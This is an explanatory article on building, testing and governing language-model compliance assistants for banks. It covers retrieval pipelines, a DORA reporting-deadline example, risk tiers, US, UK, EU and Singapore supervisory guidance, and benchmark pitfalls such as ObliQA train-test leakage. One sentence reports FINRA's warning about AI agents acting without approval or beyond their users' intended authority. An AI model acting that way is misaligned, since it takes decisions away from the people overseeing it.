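# Language-model assistants for regulatory compliance: testing, auditing and deploying them

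## What a compliance assistant does and how it works

A compliance assistant is a system that uses a language model to answer questions about regulations or judge whether a case meets them. A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is software that has learned from large amounts of text to write text of its own. Compliance assistants are usually used by banks and other financial firms, because these firms work under long rulebooks, which are sets of binding rules that regulators publish in numbered provisions and often amend. Firms search these rulebooks for obligations, which are things a rule requires a named party to do or not do, together with the conditions and exceptions.

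Regulatory compliance involves a lot of reading. The rulebooks of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone, supply the questions in the ObliQA benchmark and contain 40 documents and 640,000 words, according to *RIRAG* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024). *RIRAG* also cites an estimate that complying with regulations took up about 3.2% of all working hours in the United States between 1980 and 2020.

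### The work and the people who do it

Compliance work starts with noticing that the rules have changed. Until January 2025, payment service providers in the EU, including banks, reported major incidents under guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA). EBA (2025) announced the repeal of these guidelines on 17 January 2025, the day the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) began to apply across the financial sector. Firms now file incident reports under several laws, including DORA. The proposed Digital Omnibus would give them a single entry point for these reports, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member governments' position on the proposal.

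The bank then has to find the obligations that apply to it and work out what they mean for the case at hand, such as whether an outage counts as "major". Next, it compares those obligations with its controls, which are the procedures, approvals and system checks that keep it within the rules. Finally, it records the conclusion and the reasons, ideally as an audit trail that an outsider can follow later. A mistake in an early step makes the later steps unreliable. For example, a team that missed the 2025 repeal could interpret the old guidelines carefully and still give bad advice.

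The Three Lines Model, from a professional body called the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), is the usual description of who does what. The current version, dated 8 July 2026, is one of the IIA's *Statements of Position*. According to Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, business staff own the risks and run the controls day to day. Specialist functions, including compliance, advise, monitor and challenge them. Internal audit gives independent assurance and takes no management decisions.

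In *Compliance functions* (2026), the Basel Committee, the global standard setter for bank supervision, expects banks' compliance staff to advise senior management on the rules, help write guidance for employees, identify compliance risks, test whether the bank complies, and report the results. In some banks, a separate legal department gives the advice and the compliance department does the monitoring. Internal audit reviews the compliance function. Under the Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), internal auditors should not design, select or operate controls, so auditors who helped choose a compliance assistant are badly placed to review it.

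The external auditor works for an outside firm and gives an opinion only on the bank's financial statements. *External audit* (Basel Committee, 2026) notes that in some jurisdictions the auditor must also alert the supervisor, the public authority that receives the bank's reports and can act on them, to matters of material significance. The board and senior management remain responsible for compliance even where the bank outsources parts of the work. By the same logic, a bank that relies on an assistant's answer is responsible for any resulting mistake. These Basel texts have no legal force. The Basel Committee issued them in February 2026 as a consultation draft that reorganises older guidance and is not intended to add new expectations.

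### Four jobs under one name

An invented case helps to separate the tasks people give an assistant. A bank becomes aware of an outage at 07:00 on a Saturday and classifies it as a major incident at 10:00. When must it send the first report to its supervisor?

The answer is in Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), which supplements DORA. Four of its paragraphs matter:

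- Paragraph 1 requires the initial report as early as possible, within four hours of classifying the incident as major and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.
- Paragraph 4 allows a firm whose deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday to report by noon of the next working day.
- Paragraph 5 removes that extension for initial and intermediate reports by credit institutions (the legal term that covers banks) and certain other firms.
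- Paragraph 6 allows supervisors to remove it, by a decision they notify to the firm, for other firms that are significant or systemic.

So the report is due at 14:00 on Saturday.

The simplest job for an assistant is to retrieve provisions. It returns paragraphs 1, 4 and 5, and a person reads them. An assistant that answers questions writes "by 14:00 on Saturday" and gives reasons. To give a verdict, the assistant also needs the facts of a case. If the bank filed its report at 16:30, the assistant should answer "violates". The remaining job is to find gaps between the rules and the firm's controls. For example, the assistant reads the bank's incident procedure, finds that staff may leave weekend incidents until Monday noon, and flags the conflict.

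Good performance at one of these tasks is weak evidence of good performance at the others. Someone who receives the provisions can still notice an exception, which they couldn't do from a one-word verdict. Gap finding is also difficult because it often means noticing that something is absent, such as a control nobody ever wrote. Most of the technical detail below comes from work on fetching and answering. Gokhan and colleagues treat those two as separate tasks and leave the comparison of a firm's internal documents with the rules to future research. They use "regulatory gap analysis" to mean finding vague or contradictory passages in the regulations themselves.

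### One question through a retrieval system

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they fetch passages from a document collection and then write an answer from them. They do this because a model's memory of particular clauses is unreliable. The Saturday question passes through five steps, each of which can fail in its own way.

**Splitting.** Before users ask questions, the system splits the rulebook into passages. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) uses 13,705 passages from the 40 Abu Dhabi documents. Splitting at numbered paragraphs, the obvious choice, can separate an exception from its rule. For example, paragraph 5 of the Commission's regulation becomes a passage that opens "Paragraph 4 shall not apply" and never mentions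 weekends. Larger passages keep an exception with its rule but mix several subjects, which makes each subject harder to match to a question.

This step also includes choosing the documents, which creates a risk of including a superseded version. The page for the EBA's *Guidelines on major incidents reporting under PSD2*, the EU's payment services directive, still lists the old guidelines with the status "Repealed". Software that copies the text without that label will add repealed guidelines to the collection alongside rules still in force.

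**Searching.** Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words. The standard formula is BM25. In the Saturday case, keyword search favours paragraph 4, which grants the extension, over paragraph 5, which takes it away. This is because the question contains the word "bank", which also appears in paragraph 4 as part of "bank holiday", while paragraph 5 uses "credit institutions" instead.

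Meaning-based search can fix this. A second model converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers. It is trained to give similar lists to texts with related meanings, such as "bank" and "credit institution". But as Deußer and colleagues point out, provisions in different chapters often use nearly identical wording and differ in scope or exemptions, so the method can give them similar lists even when only one applies. In the Abu Dhabi rules, for example, stress testing for liquidity risk appears in several chapters. Meaning-based search also gives too little weight to exact identifiers such as rule numbers, so many systems run keyword search as well. The typical error at this step is missing a relevant passage.

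**Ranking.** The system now merges the two sets of scores. Deußer and colleagues divide each score by the highest one for that question, so that the best passage gets 1, and then compute

combined score = 0.8 × meaning score + 0.2 × keyword score.

They keep the top ten passages, drop those that score below 0.7, and cut the list off wherever the score falls by more than 0.2 between consecutive passages. In an invented example, paragraph 4 scores 0.95 for meaning and 0.90 for keywords, and paragraph 5 scores 0.80 and 0.15. Paragraph 4 gets a combined score of 0.94 and stays. Paragraph 5 gets 0.67, so they drop it even though the search found it.

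The researchers say they use this filter because their scoring method penalizes an answer for leaving out obligations found in weakly relevant passages. A bank has different interests and might well accept some less relevant material to keep paragraph 5.

**Drafting.** The language model receives the question, the remaining passages and an instruction to answer from them. Given paragraphs 1 and 4 but not paragraph 5, it is likely to answer "noon on Monday", 46 hours after the real deadline. It can also omit the exception even when paragraph 5 is present, because it condenses several provisions into a few sentences.

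Another drafting error is to apply a rule to the wrong firm. An assistant might write that the bank has until Monday noon "unless the supervisor has notified you otherwise". This describes paragraph 6 fairly, but that paragraph covers firms other than those in paragraph 5, so it doesn't apply to the bank. An assistant could also overcorrect and deny the bank the weekend extension for every report. Paragraph 5 mentions only initial and intermediate reports, so the bank's final report keeps the extension.

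**Citing.** Last, the system attaches sources. It may invent a citation, such as Article 5(7) when Article 5 ends at paragraph 6. A correct answer with the wrong source is more awkward. According to the CSSF, Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the old payment-services regime required the initial report four hours after classification, as the current rules do. An assistant that relies on the old text therefore gives the bank the right deadline but cites a rule that no longer applies to it. The same mistake would produce the wrong deadline for the final report, which used to be due within 20 working days after business returned to normal and is now due within a month after the intermediate report or its latest update.

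### Grounding, and why fluent answers hide errors

An answer is grounded if the source text given to the system supports each of its claims. A grounded answer can still be wrong. If the system was given only paragraphs 1 and 4, "noon on Monday" is fully grounded, because both support it, but it is not the correct deadline. An answer can also be correct without being grounded. A model may reproduce the right deadline from its training data without a supporting passage, and a reviewer then has to redo the research to confirm it. Grounding lets a reviewer check an answer against the passages the search returned, but whether the search returned enough needs a separate test.

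Fluency makes the checking harder because a language model is just as fluent when it is wrong. A human adviser's hesitant or clumsy reply is some warning that they are out of their depth, but a model's polished prose gives no such warning. Without source text, a model may paraphrase provisions that do not exist or leave out binding conditions, and, as Deußer and colleagues write, "it sounds equally confident in both cases". When they ran two small models without any passages, the output was plausible regulatory prose that misstated obligations, omitted conditions and cited nothing.

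Omission is probably harder to catch than invention. A reviewer who looks up the invented Article 5(7) will find within a minute that there is no such paragraph. But reviewers ordinarily check an answer by comparing it with each provision it cites, and the Monday answer would pass that check because paragraphs 1 and 4 contain exactly what it attributes to them. To notice that paragraph 5 is missing, the reviewer must already know about it or search the rulebook again from scratch, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save. This is an inference from how checking works; Deußer and colleagues did not measure how often human reviewers catch either fault.

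### Small local models and hosted frontier models

Firms also differ in which language model they use for the writing, and this affects how much they can learn from published results. A hosted frontier model is one of the most capable models available and runs on its provider's computers, so the firm has to send its questions out. A local model runs on the firm's own machines.

The main reason to run a model locally is confidentiality. The regulations are public, but a question such as "our payment system failed at 07:00, when must we report it?" reveals confidential information about the firm. Deußer and colleagues write that many institutions therefore cannot send queries to a hosted model. In practice, they write, this limits institutions to models of up to roughly 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), compressed to fit on ordinary hardware. They add that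 the limit depends on the firm's budget, so some firms can run larger models locally. But small models have the least legal knowledge and the weakest grounding, so a firm whose contracts and supervisor allow it to send its questions out has good reason to prefer a stronger hosted model.

Results for small local models do not carry over to hosted frontier models, or the reverse, even when the documents and the search are the same. Deußer and colleagues tested five models of 2 to 12 billion parameters as answer writers, but no hosted frontier model. Gokhan and colleagues used a hosted GPT-4 model from 2023 to write all their answers, so their results are little guide to how a small local model or a frontier model of late 2026 would perform.

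The differences between models are also hard to predict. When Deußer and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt, the answer scores of Qwen2.5-7B rose, while those of Teuken-7B, Gemma-2-2B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 fell. They attribute the lower scores to weaker instruction-following, which led models to copy the length and shape of the short examples and cut their lists of obligations to match. A prompt tuned on a hosted model could likewise cause a local model to leave out obligations.

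Gains from extra training transfer no better to other areas of law. The researchers trained adapters, small sets of added weights that adjust a model to a task, on 150 to 200 examples. The adapters improved three of the five models on the Abu Dhabi rules. For the other two, either training the adapter or merging it into the model failed. On questions about Australian case law, two of the three adapted models did worse than their unadapted versions.

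The system searches for the relevant provisions before the language model writes anything, so changing the model doesn't affect how often the search finds the right provision, provided the documents, questions and search settings stay the same. A firm that switches from a local model to a hosted one can therefore keep its search accuracy figures, but it has to test the answers again.

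## Deciding what the system may do and how much proof that use needs

Before testing an assistant, a firm has to decide what to use it for. An assistant that finds the right provision nine times out of ten might be good enough for specialists who know the rulebook and will often notice when something is missing, but not for a branch manager who will act on whatever it returns.

### The permitted-use statement

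The firm should record this decision in a permitted-use statement, which sets out what the system may do and where it must stop. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, offers a good starting point. Its *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, 4 November 2026) introduced a framework for examiners who review banks' use of artificial intelligence, which the OCC now calls "super intelligence" even when the system is quite simple.

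Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may record before deployment and again after a material change: what the system is and isn't designed to do, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it may access, what actions it could take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. It is easy to overlook that other software may invoke the system. For example, if the IT department connects a search aid to the software that handles outages, that software may start acting on answers nobody has read.

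The statement for a compliance assistant needs three further entries. One is the rules the assistant covers. "EU incident reporting" is too vague, because it could include the guidelines that the EBA repealed in 2025. The statement should name each law, the date of the version in the collection, and the group companies the answers apply to. The companies matter because a bank's insurance subsidiary might have a weekend extension on reporting deadlines that the bank doesn't have.

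Another consideration is what happens if an answer is wrong, which is best described as a specific event. A tester who reads "the supervisor hears about Saturday's outage on Monday" knows to look for missed exceptions and wrong deadlines, which "high impact" would not make clear.

The last question is who remains responsible. The board and senior management do in any case, but the system also needs an owner with the authority to switch it off. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as writing text) in its critical processes. Naming a committee isn't enough, and neither is naming the vendor, whose contract typically caps its liability at twelve months of fees, according to the same piece.

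### Three uses, three tiers

Firms usually sort their AI systems into risk tiers and demand more evidence for the higher ones. The OCC framework suggests assigning tiers based on the potential consequences of a failure, the transfer of agency (how much of the deciding or acting the bank hands over) and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the framework's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

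Morrison Foerster lists more detailed factors behind these tests, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, how well anyone can explain the output, and which other systems depend on it. The framework also contains an illustrative tiering method and tier definitions, which examiners may draw on but banks don't have to adopt.

The commentator Meghji suggests three tiers. High-tier systems directly affect credit decisions, anti-money-laundering work, capital or customer outcomes. Medium-tier systems inform human decisions with material consequences. Low-tier systems help with productivity, drafting, summarising and internal tools. Meghji advises banks to write down the criteria before classifying anything, so that they can defend the result to an examiner. The three worked examples below combine these tiers with the OCC's tests and have no official standing.

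When a bank gives its compliance staff a search aid, the tool only finds the text, and a specialist still decides what it means. The search aid therefore belongs in the low tier, provided that staff can still find provisions in other ways and do so when the answer matters. If the tool becomes the only way anyone looks things up, any paragraph it misses will also be missing from the bank's decision. The same software would then belong in the medium tier.

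**Drafting a gap analysis.** The system drafts a list of gaps for an analyst to check. This is a medium-tier use because managers will use the document to decide which procedures to fix, although a quick reading of Meghji's list would put drafting in the low tier. If the draft leaves out the instruction that lets staff hold weekend incidents until Monday noon, that instruction could stay in force for another year and delay several reports. The analyst's review helps, though less with omissions.

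**An agent that clears cases without review.** Suppose an agent reads each entry in the bank's outage log, decides whether the outage is major, and closes the ones it considers minor. This use is high-tier on all three tests because wrongly closing a major outage leaves the supervisor uninformed, the agent both decides and acts, and nobody looks at closed cases. The bank can file a report later, but the supervisor will have lost the early warning.

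Adding a person to the process lowers the tier only if that person can change the outcome. Morrison Foerster explain the framework's two terms for such a person. A human "in the loop" reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, as the analyst does with the gap analysis. A human "on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. A manager who reads a weekly summary of closed outages is neither, because the reporting deadlines are only hours long and the summary arrives too late for the manager to step in.

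The three uses should not all go in one tier just because they run on the same product. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes a costly example of overly broad categories. In the early 2000s, markets and regulators for a time treated all AAA-rated debt as low risk, whether it was ordinary corporate debt or a slice of a complex mortgage product. A single entry for "compliance assistant" in a bank's inventory could similarly group together uses with different risks.

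### From a tier to an amount of proof

A tier tells the bank that it needs more evidence, but not how much. Some simple statistics help here. Suppose the bank can accept missing 1 in 100 reportable outages. The agent works alone, so it has to meet that standard by itself. If it misses a share *p* of reportable outages, the chance that it gets *n* of them right in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 1%, this chance drops to about 5% when *n* reaches 300. So if the agent handles 300 reportable outages without a miss, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, a test of *n* cases with no failures supports, with the same confidence, a failure rate below 3/*n*. This assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the agent will handle in use. The cases in a vendor's hand-picked demonstration won't meet these conditions.

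The test cases also have to be reportable outages, because a random sample of all outages would contain too few of them. If 2% of the outages in the log are reportable, a random sample of 300 contains about six. An agent that closed every case would be right 98% of the time but miss every reportable outage. Even an agent that got all six right could, at the same level of confidence, be missing up to 39% of reportable outages. Few banks have had 300 reportable outages, so most would have to test on invented ones, which are weaker evidence. That alone is a strong reason not to let an agent close such cases without review.

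Review reduces the amount of proof the assistant needs:

errors that get through = assistant's miss rate × share of those misses that reviewers also miss.

If analysts catch 80% of the gaps that a draft leaves out, the assistant can miss 5% of gaps and the bank will still miss only 1%. Sixty test cases without a failure would support a miss rate below 5%. If analysts catch only half, the assistant's miss rate has to stay below 2%, which takes 150 cases without a failure to support. The catch rate has to be measured in a trial with real reviewers, because a guess could be badly wrong. For the search aid, 30 questions without a missed provision support a miss rate below 10%, which may be enough for specialists who also search for themselves.

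A system can perform well on average and still make a rare, serious mistake. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, monitoring under the framework may address both average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm. A bank could list a few errors it won't accept, such as relying on a repealed rule, and count a test as failed if any of them occurs even once.

### What US bank supervisors have published

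For 15 years, US banks organised this kind of evidence around SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk (the risk of harm from wrong or misused models). The OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2011-12. On 17 April 2026, both agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with shorter principles, numbered SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC.

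The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The exclusion clearly covers an assistant that drafts answers and an agent that clears cases. Whether it covers a search aid is less certain, because the software that scores passages for meaning generates no text and its scores are arguably quantitative estimates. The OCC says in its November framework that the April principles apply to systems that are neither generative nor agentic. The April guidance could therefore cover a bank's search step but exclude its drafting step. This is an inference from the definitions, and no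 agency has ruled on it.

Neither document binds banks. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance with the April guidance "alone" will not bring supervisory criticism, which leaves room for criticism on other grounds. Under the OCC's rule on the role of guidance, reproduced by CustomsMobile, examiners can't criticise a bank for departing from guidance, but they can cite guidance as an example of sound practice. They can also criticise a practice that could harm consumers, threaten the bank's soundness or lead to a breach of law. A bank that relies on a poorly tested assistant and files late reports could face criticism for both the late reports and the weak process behind them.

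The November framework is for examiners. Banks do not have to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), nor do they need a separate risk category or risk appetite for AI. The OCC groups its sixteen components into six pillars:

- **Purpose:** what the system may do.
- **Risk:** what happens if its output or action is not fit for purpose.
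- **Control:** what prevents unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions.
- **Oversight:** who monitors the system and who is accountable for it.
- **Resilience:** how the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures while critical work continues.
- **Assurance:** what evidence shows that the controls still work, including tests, vendor checks, records and internal audit.

A permitted-use statement answers several questions that bank examiners were already asking by June 2026. *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Daily Record that month, cites three unnamed people familiar with the examinations. They said that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners ask banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. Examiners also ask whether a tool can reach data beyond its authorised limits,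 whether the bank has a "kill switch", and who may use it. One of the three said that examiners ask about exit plans in case a vendor suffers a safety breach.

About 79% of US banks also have a state supervisor, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026 the state agencies' umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. A state-supervised bank should compare its own risk tiers with the published ones before an examination, since the labels may not match.

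It is harder to predict how closely examiners will look at a compliance assistant. In August the OCC and FDIC told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). A search aid may attract little attention under that policy, but the bank's legal obligations are the same whether or not an examiner asks about the tool.

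### Broker-dealers, the UK, the EU and Singapore

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US broker-dealers, applies its existing rules to AI. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, from June 2024, FINRA says that if a firm relies on AI as part of its system for supervising staff, its procedures should address model risk, data privacy and integrity, and model accuracy. In its oversight report for 2026, FINRA also warns about AI agents that act without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them.

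The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing ones, including the Senior Managers Regime, under which named executives answer for particular parts of a firm. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee found this approach too passive and asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on what senior managers must do to meet their responsibilities for AI.

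The EU regulates AI by use, and Annex III of its AI Act lists high-risk uses. Answering a bank's questions about regulations is not among them. The closest entry covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret the law, and similar uses in dispute resolution, but not a bank's compliance department. The search aid, the gap analysis and the outage agent would therefore normally not be high-risk, though that could change if the cases concern individuals. The list includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness and systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour, and the latter might cover an agent that checks staff for misconduct. A bank that rents a hosted model may also have to follow DORA's rules on technology suppliers, however the AI Act classifies the system.

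The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions in November 2025. Under that draft, firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The OCC, by contrast, gives little weight to technical sophistication. A group that operates in both countries might therefore rate the same search aid differently in each, and should check the current MAS text before choosing a tier.

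### Room to adapt or left guessing

Bankers and commentators disagree about whether such light guidance helps. One argument for it, made by people quoted in The Daily Record, is that AI is developing much faster than regulators can learn and write rules, so formal guidance could soon be out of date. The OCC (2026) presented the April revision as part of an effort to tailor supervision and reduce unnecessary burden, and the American Bankers Association welcomed the room for responsible innovation. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* adds that testing every scenario before deployment is getting harder, so banks and supervisors might rely more on continuous monitoring and automatic stops that catch problems as they appear.

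That argument suits some uses better than others, because monitoring works only when errors show up quickly and the bank can undo them. A wrongly closed outage may never show up, so the bank needs evidence before it lets the system close outages.

On the other side, American Banker's contributor accepts that the old guidance was a poor fit for language models but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its AI, and the bank has to guess what will satisfy them. The contributor notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that SR 11-7 was effectively a rule. That finding concerned whether Congress should have had a chance to review the text, so it is weak evidence of how strictly examiners would apply its successor. Stanley (2026) likewise argues in *Regulatory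 silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must face the risks even without definitive guidance.

Longer guidance would not necessarily end the guessing. In October 2025, while SR 11-7 was still in force, the Consumer Bankers Association complained in *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* (2025) that supervisors interpreted existing risk guidance inconsistently and that this held back AI adoption. Banks that want more detail can already find it in the risk management framework for AI in finance that the US Treasury issued in February 2026, according to Kuehner-Hebert's *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (2026). The framework has 230 control objectives, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, also thinks that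 examiners have usable tools.

The November framework answers part of the objection, because banks can now see what OCC examiners may ask, but it still sets no pass mark. This hardly matters for a search aid, since a bank can start small and correct mistakes as it goes. The objection is much stronger for an agent that clears cases, where a bank could spend a year collecting evidence and then learn that its examiner wanted more. More guidance may follow. In April the agencies said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, and the law firm Orrick (2026) thinks the replies may shape later expectations. Until then, the safest course for a bank is to set a standard before testing, record its reasons, and be ready to defend it.

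### A one-page specification

The permitted use, the tier and the required proof fit on one page, as in the example below for an invented bank that wants help with gap analyses. The bank chose its own numbers using the calculations above and fixed them before seeing any results, so that nobody could adjust the standard to fit the product.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Compare the bank's incident procedures with the reporting rules and draft a list of possible gaps, citing the paragraph behind each one |
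| Not permitted | Advising on a live incident, changing a procedure, or certifying that a procedure complies |
| Users | Eight named compliance analysts; no other software may call the system |
| Rules covered | DORA and Delegated Regulation 2025/301, in the versions in force on a stated date, as they apply to the bank but not its subsidiaries |
| Data and access | Can read incident procedures; has no access to customer data and cannot edit any file |
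| If it is wrong | A faulty procedure stays in use and the bank reports a major incident late |
| Tier | Medium: the output informs decisions with material consequences, and a person approves it first |
| Human control | An analyst checks each draft against the full text of the rules; the head of compliance approves the final version |
| Responsible person | The head of compliance, by name, with a named deputy; either may switch the system off |
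| Missed gaps | None in 60 test procedures that each contain one known gap |
| False alarms | On no more than 12 of 60 test procedures that comply |
| Sources | Every cited paragraph exists, is in force and applies to the bank; one repealed rule fails the test |
| Use of the rule | The system stops reporting a gap when testers change the rule so that the procedure complies |
| Reviewers | In a trial, analysts catch at least 80% of the gaps missing from drafts |
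| Retest | After any change to the model, instructions, search settings or rules |
| Suspend | If a draft relies on a repealed rule, or an approved analysis turns out to have missed a gap that delayed a report |

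## Reading a benchmark score for questions about a rulebook

After a bank has written its specification, it will usually see benchmark scores from a vendor or a research paper before it has any results of its own. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that anyone can run a system on. ObliQA, the benchmark built from the 40 Abu Dhabi Global Market documents, is a good one to learn on because several groups have published scores on it, and some of them have also found that certain scores mean little.

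### Where the questions come from

GPT-4, not compliance officers, wrote ObliQA's 27,869 questions. Gokhan and colleagues gave it a passage containing an obligation and asked for a realistic question that the passage implicitly answers. For questions that span several passages, they sorted the rules into 69 topics, drew random groups of rules from each topic, and asked for questions that a compliance officer might put to the regulator. About three quarters of the questions are based on a single passage.

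A much smaller model then checked each question with its passage. It was an inference model, which estimates how likely one text is to support another, contradict it, or do neither. The researchers dropped passages that contradicted their question, along with neutral ones that leaned towards contradiction. This is an odd test, because a question asserts very little for a passage to support or contradict, so a passage may pass just by being on the same subject.

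Experts from the Abu Dhabi regulator reviewed 991 of the questions and accepted all of them as questions they would expect. They marked 86.9% of the accompanying passages as relevant and another 9% as relevant but not a direct answer. Gokhan and Briscoe (2025), in *Grounded Answers from Multi-Passage Regulations*, later used GPT-4.1 to recheck 31,037 question-passage pairings, all from questions with several passages. It classified 13.6% of the passages as direct answers, 66% as related context and 20.5% as unconnected to the question. The two reviews used different samples and standards, and no expert has audited the GPT-4.1 review, so the true share of bad pairings is uncertain.

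For example, one question that appears in both papers asks which indicators the manager of a "Passported Fund" should monitor. One of its two official answer passages is about the duty of "Reporting UAE Financial Institutions" to set up compliance systems under a different set of regulations. A search system is probably right to leave this passage out, but it loses half the marks for the question if it does.

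### How staff ask

Questions written with the passage open tend to reuse its words. Given Article 5 of the Commission's regulation, GPT-4 might produce "Within what period must a financial entity submit the initial notification after classifying an incident as major?", which shares half a dozen useful words with the rule. Someone at the bank would be more likely to type "payments down since 7, when do we report", which shares almost none.

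Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, measured this difference for a chatbot at a Warsaw university faculty. They compared 1,851 generated questions with 322 that students said they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8. The chatbot's search put the right page among its top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on the settings, but for only 53% to 55% of the students' questions. Returning the same five popular pages for every question would have scored about as well on the students' questions.

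Those percentages exclude the 49% of student questions that no single page could answer, because they were too vague or depended on live data or personal circumstances. ObliQA doesn't deliberately include such questions, since GPT-4 wrote each one from a passage that was supposed to answer it. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a system will indicate when the rulebook doesn't settle a question.

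The drop could be smaller in a bank than among students asking about timetables, because compliance staff know the vocabulary and may write longer questions. Some regulatory benchmarks start from real questions. Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FinRegQA-EU*, collected 2,138 questions that firms had put to the EU's banking and securities regulators, together with the official answers. Ju and Lee (2026), in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, began with 56 questions from the official FAQ of a Korean research-funding institute and had a model expand them to 231. Answering one of these may require a duty from a statute, its conditions from a decree and a money limit from a ministerial notice.

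The benchmark questions aren't a random sample of what staff ask. Firms write to a regulator when a rule's text is unclear, so the EU questions are probably harder than everyday ones.

### A leak between training and test

Developers often train a search system on one part of a benchmark and test it on the rest. Deußer and colleagues point out that the training and test questions in ObliQA's published version come from the same documents. The benchmark has about twice as many questions as the rulebooks have passages, so the passage that answers a test question often also answers a training question. A trained system can therefore score well partly by memorizing passages from the training questions.

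A search system can find many of the right passages for ObliQA questions by reusing answers from the training data. *MST-R* (Malviya, Dhingra and Singh, 2024), which won the search part of a 2025 competition on ObliQA, combined four search methods. One of them finds the training questions most similar to the new one and returns the passages that answered them, without searching the rulebook. On its own, this method had a Recall@10 of 0.35, and it found 79% of the right passages when it could return forty.

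Deußer and colleagues removed the leak by splitting the benchmark by document. They assigned 32 documents to training, 6 to validation (normally used for adjusting a system) and 2 to the final test. They dropped questions whose passages fell into different groups, which removed 989 question–passage pairs. A search for remaining overlap flagged 139 pairs of similar questions, but on inspection these concerned distinct obligations with similar wording.

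These results don't show how much the leak inflated earlier scores, because the gap between old and new scores has other causes too. Keyword search isn't trained on questions, so the leak can't help it, yet its Recall@10 was 0.761 on the original test questions and 0.678 on the new set. Either the new questions are harder for other reasons, or the two teams ran keyword search differently.

Deußer and colleagues report all their new results on the six validation documents and leave the two test documents unused. They also used validation scores to decide how long to train the search model, so the published figure may be slightly too high.

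Whether the leak matters to a bank depends on how it will use the system. If the bank generates practice questions from its entire rulebook and trains its search on them, staff will be asking about passages the system has already seen, so a score on familiar documents is the better guide to how it will perform. If the product was trained on other firms' rules, or the questions concern a regulation that came into force last month, the score on unseen documents is the relevant one.

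### What a Recall@10 of 0.774 means

Deußer and colleagues started with LegalBERT, a small language model trained on legal text. Without further training it put the right passage in the top ten only 25.6% of the time. They then improved it in three steps:

1. They turned each training question into a statement, hid about 80% of its words, and trained the model to restore them with the help of the passage that answers the question. Recall@10 rose to 0.495.
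2. They gave the model batches of sixteen questions and their passages and trained it to match each question to its own passage rather than the other fifteen. This raised the score to 0.732.
3. They added keyword search, with the 0.8 and 0.2 weights described earlier, and reached 0.774.

Training raised LegalBERT's score from 0.256 to 0.774, but no bank would deploy the untrained model for search. The useful comparisons are keyword search, at 0.678, and E5-large-v2, an off-the-shelf search model, at 0.758. The trained model's lead over E5-large-v2 amounts to about 60 of the 3,733 question–passage pairs in the test. If the pairs were all independent, each score would have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. The real margin is wider because the pairs come from only six documents, so the lead might not hold up on another rulebook.

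The last step is also the most likely to depend on how people phrase their questions. When Kucia and Gawlik added keyword search to meaning-based search, the share of generated questions with the right page in the top five results rose from 0.849 to 0.896. On the students' questions, the share fell slightly, from 0.545 to 0.527.

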